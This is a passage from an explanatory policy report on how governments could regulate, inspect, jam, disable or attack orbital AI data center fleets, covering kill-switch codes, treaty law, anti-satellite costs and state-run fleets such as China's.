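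After launch, the operator's technicians couldn't reach the chips. Forethought notes that an orbital data center has no staff on site and could be built without docking ports or removable storage. An inspection before launch might therefore remain reliable for longer than an inspection of a data center on the ground that technicians enter every day. The operator could still try to defeat the inspection through software.

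A more forceful design would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a new code from a regulator. The regulator could then shut down a fleet by withholding the code, even if the operator refused to cooperate. Nvidia, which is due to supply Starmind's first computers, argued in August 2025 that kill switches would give hackers a dangerous way into its chips. An accidental lockout would also be a greater risk in orbit, because nobody could repair the satellite. Foreign customers would have to trust the government that issued the codes. The reported terms of Starmind's license require no such hardware checks, and adding them to satellites already in orbit would be impossible.

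### Jamming, close approach and attack

If legal pressure fails, a state could interfere with the satellites physically. Jamming is the mildest method. Forethought reports that in 2026 Iran disrupted Starlink, causing the loss of more than 80 percent of data packets, before SpaceX reduced the loss to around 10 percent in some areas. Jamming can make a service unreliable in one region, but it doesn't stop the satellites' processors. The ITU's rules forbid harmful interference with other countries' lawful radio services, and Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult before activities that might harmfully interfere with another country's work in space.

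A spacecraft could also approach a satellite and push, block or damage it. In 2022 China's Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a higher orbit. No treaty bans close approaches as such. But launching a satellite doesn't change who owns it, and it remains under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it, so another country would have no general right to move or board it.

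Destroying a satellite would raise the larger question of whether doing so was an unlawful use of force. The United Nations Charter generally allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and breaking an AI rule wouldn't by itself be an armed attack. No treaty specifically bans missiles that destroy satellites. The United States promised in 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles, but this doesn't bind other countries.

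A large fleet would be expensive and slow to destroy. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a replacement satellite a few million. Even at $10 million each, weapons for 10,000 satellites would cost $100 billion, and Starmind could have a million satellites. Spacecraft that attack at close range would have to maneuver toward each target while the operator launched replacements in batches.

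Force still has some appeal as a last resort because satellites are easy to find and hard to armor, and destroying one need not kill anybody. High-powered microwaves might disable the electronics without scattering debris. Forethought adds that a reckless state could threaten to fill an orbit with debris, endangering many data centers at once. But debris would hit other countries' satellites too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that an attack on an orbital data center could disrupt weather forecasting, navigation and disaster response for years. It also warns that a government might mistake the attack for the start of a wider campaign against its satellites.

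The Lowy Institute wants governments to settle the wartime status of orbital data centers before companies deploy them. It argues that a purely civilian data center should not be treated like a system that helps choose military targets. That distinction would be hard to apply to a fleet that rents out computing, because one satellite could serve a bank and an army in the same hour, and an attacker couldn't tell from outside which customer it was serving.

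### Fleets run by states

Most of this authority depends on the operator being a company answerable to a government. A government can exempt its own fleet from the permissions that companies need. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the FCC does not license satellites that the Defense Department owns, although companies that sell satellite services to the military still need licenses. The FAA's payload review also excludes satellites that the US government owns or operates. The president, Congress and the Defense Department's own rules would govern a military orbital data center.

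No licensor has authority over another country's state-run fleet. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its government's and companies' activities in space, but doesn't let other states revoke permission for those activities. Article XII lets states visit one another's installations on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis, but doesn't cover satellites in Earth orbit. Foreign courts usually can't seize a state's noncommercial property, and fines can't make a defense ministry change how it uses AI.

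China is the most important case. Its Three-Body satellites are a joint project of a company and a government-backed laboratory, so the line between commercial and state control is already unclear. Beijing could probably order a Chinese operator to shut down more easily than Washington could order SpaceX to. Other governments' leverage would depend on what China still wanted from abroad, such as advanced chips, ground stations or customers. A fleet that used Chinese chips and rockets and served only Chinese users would need little from abroad.

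Satellites in a Chinese fleet would wear out like any others, but foreign governments couldn't stop China from launching replacements. For now, China's limited launch capacity restricts the fleet's size. Forethought expects the Long March 9, a Chinese rocket in the same class as Starship, to fly no earlier than 2030 to 2033.

Governments could agree to inspect each other's fleets, as they have done in arms control. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at satellite factories and launch sites could count AI chips and confirm that any agreed hardware checks were in place. The United States and China would both have to accept these inspections, which would let each examine some of its rival's most valuable technology.
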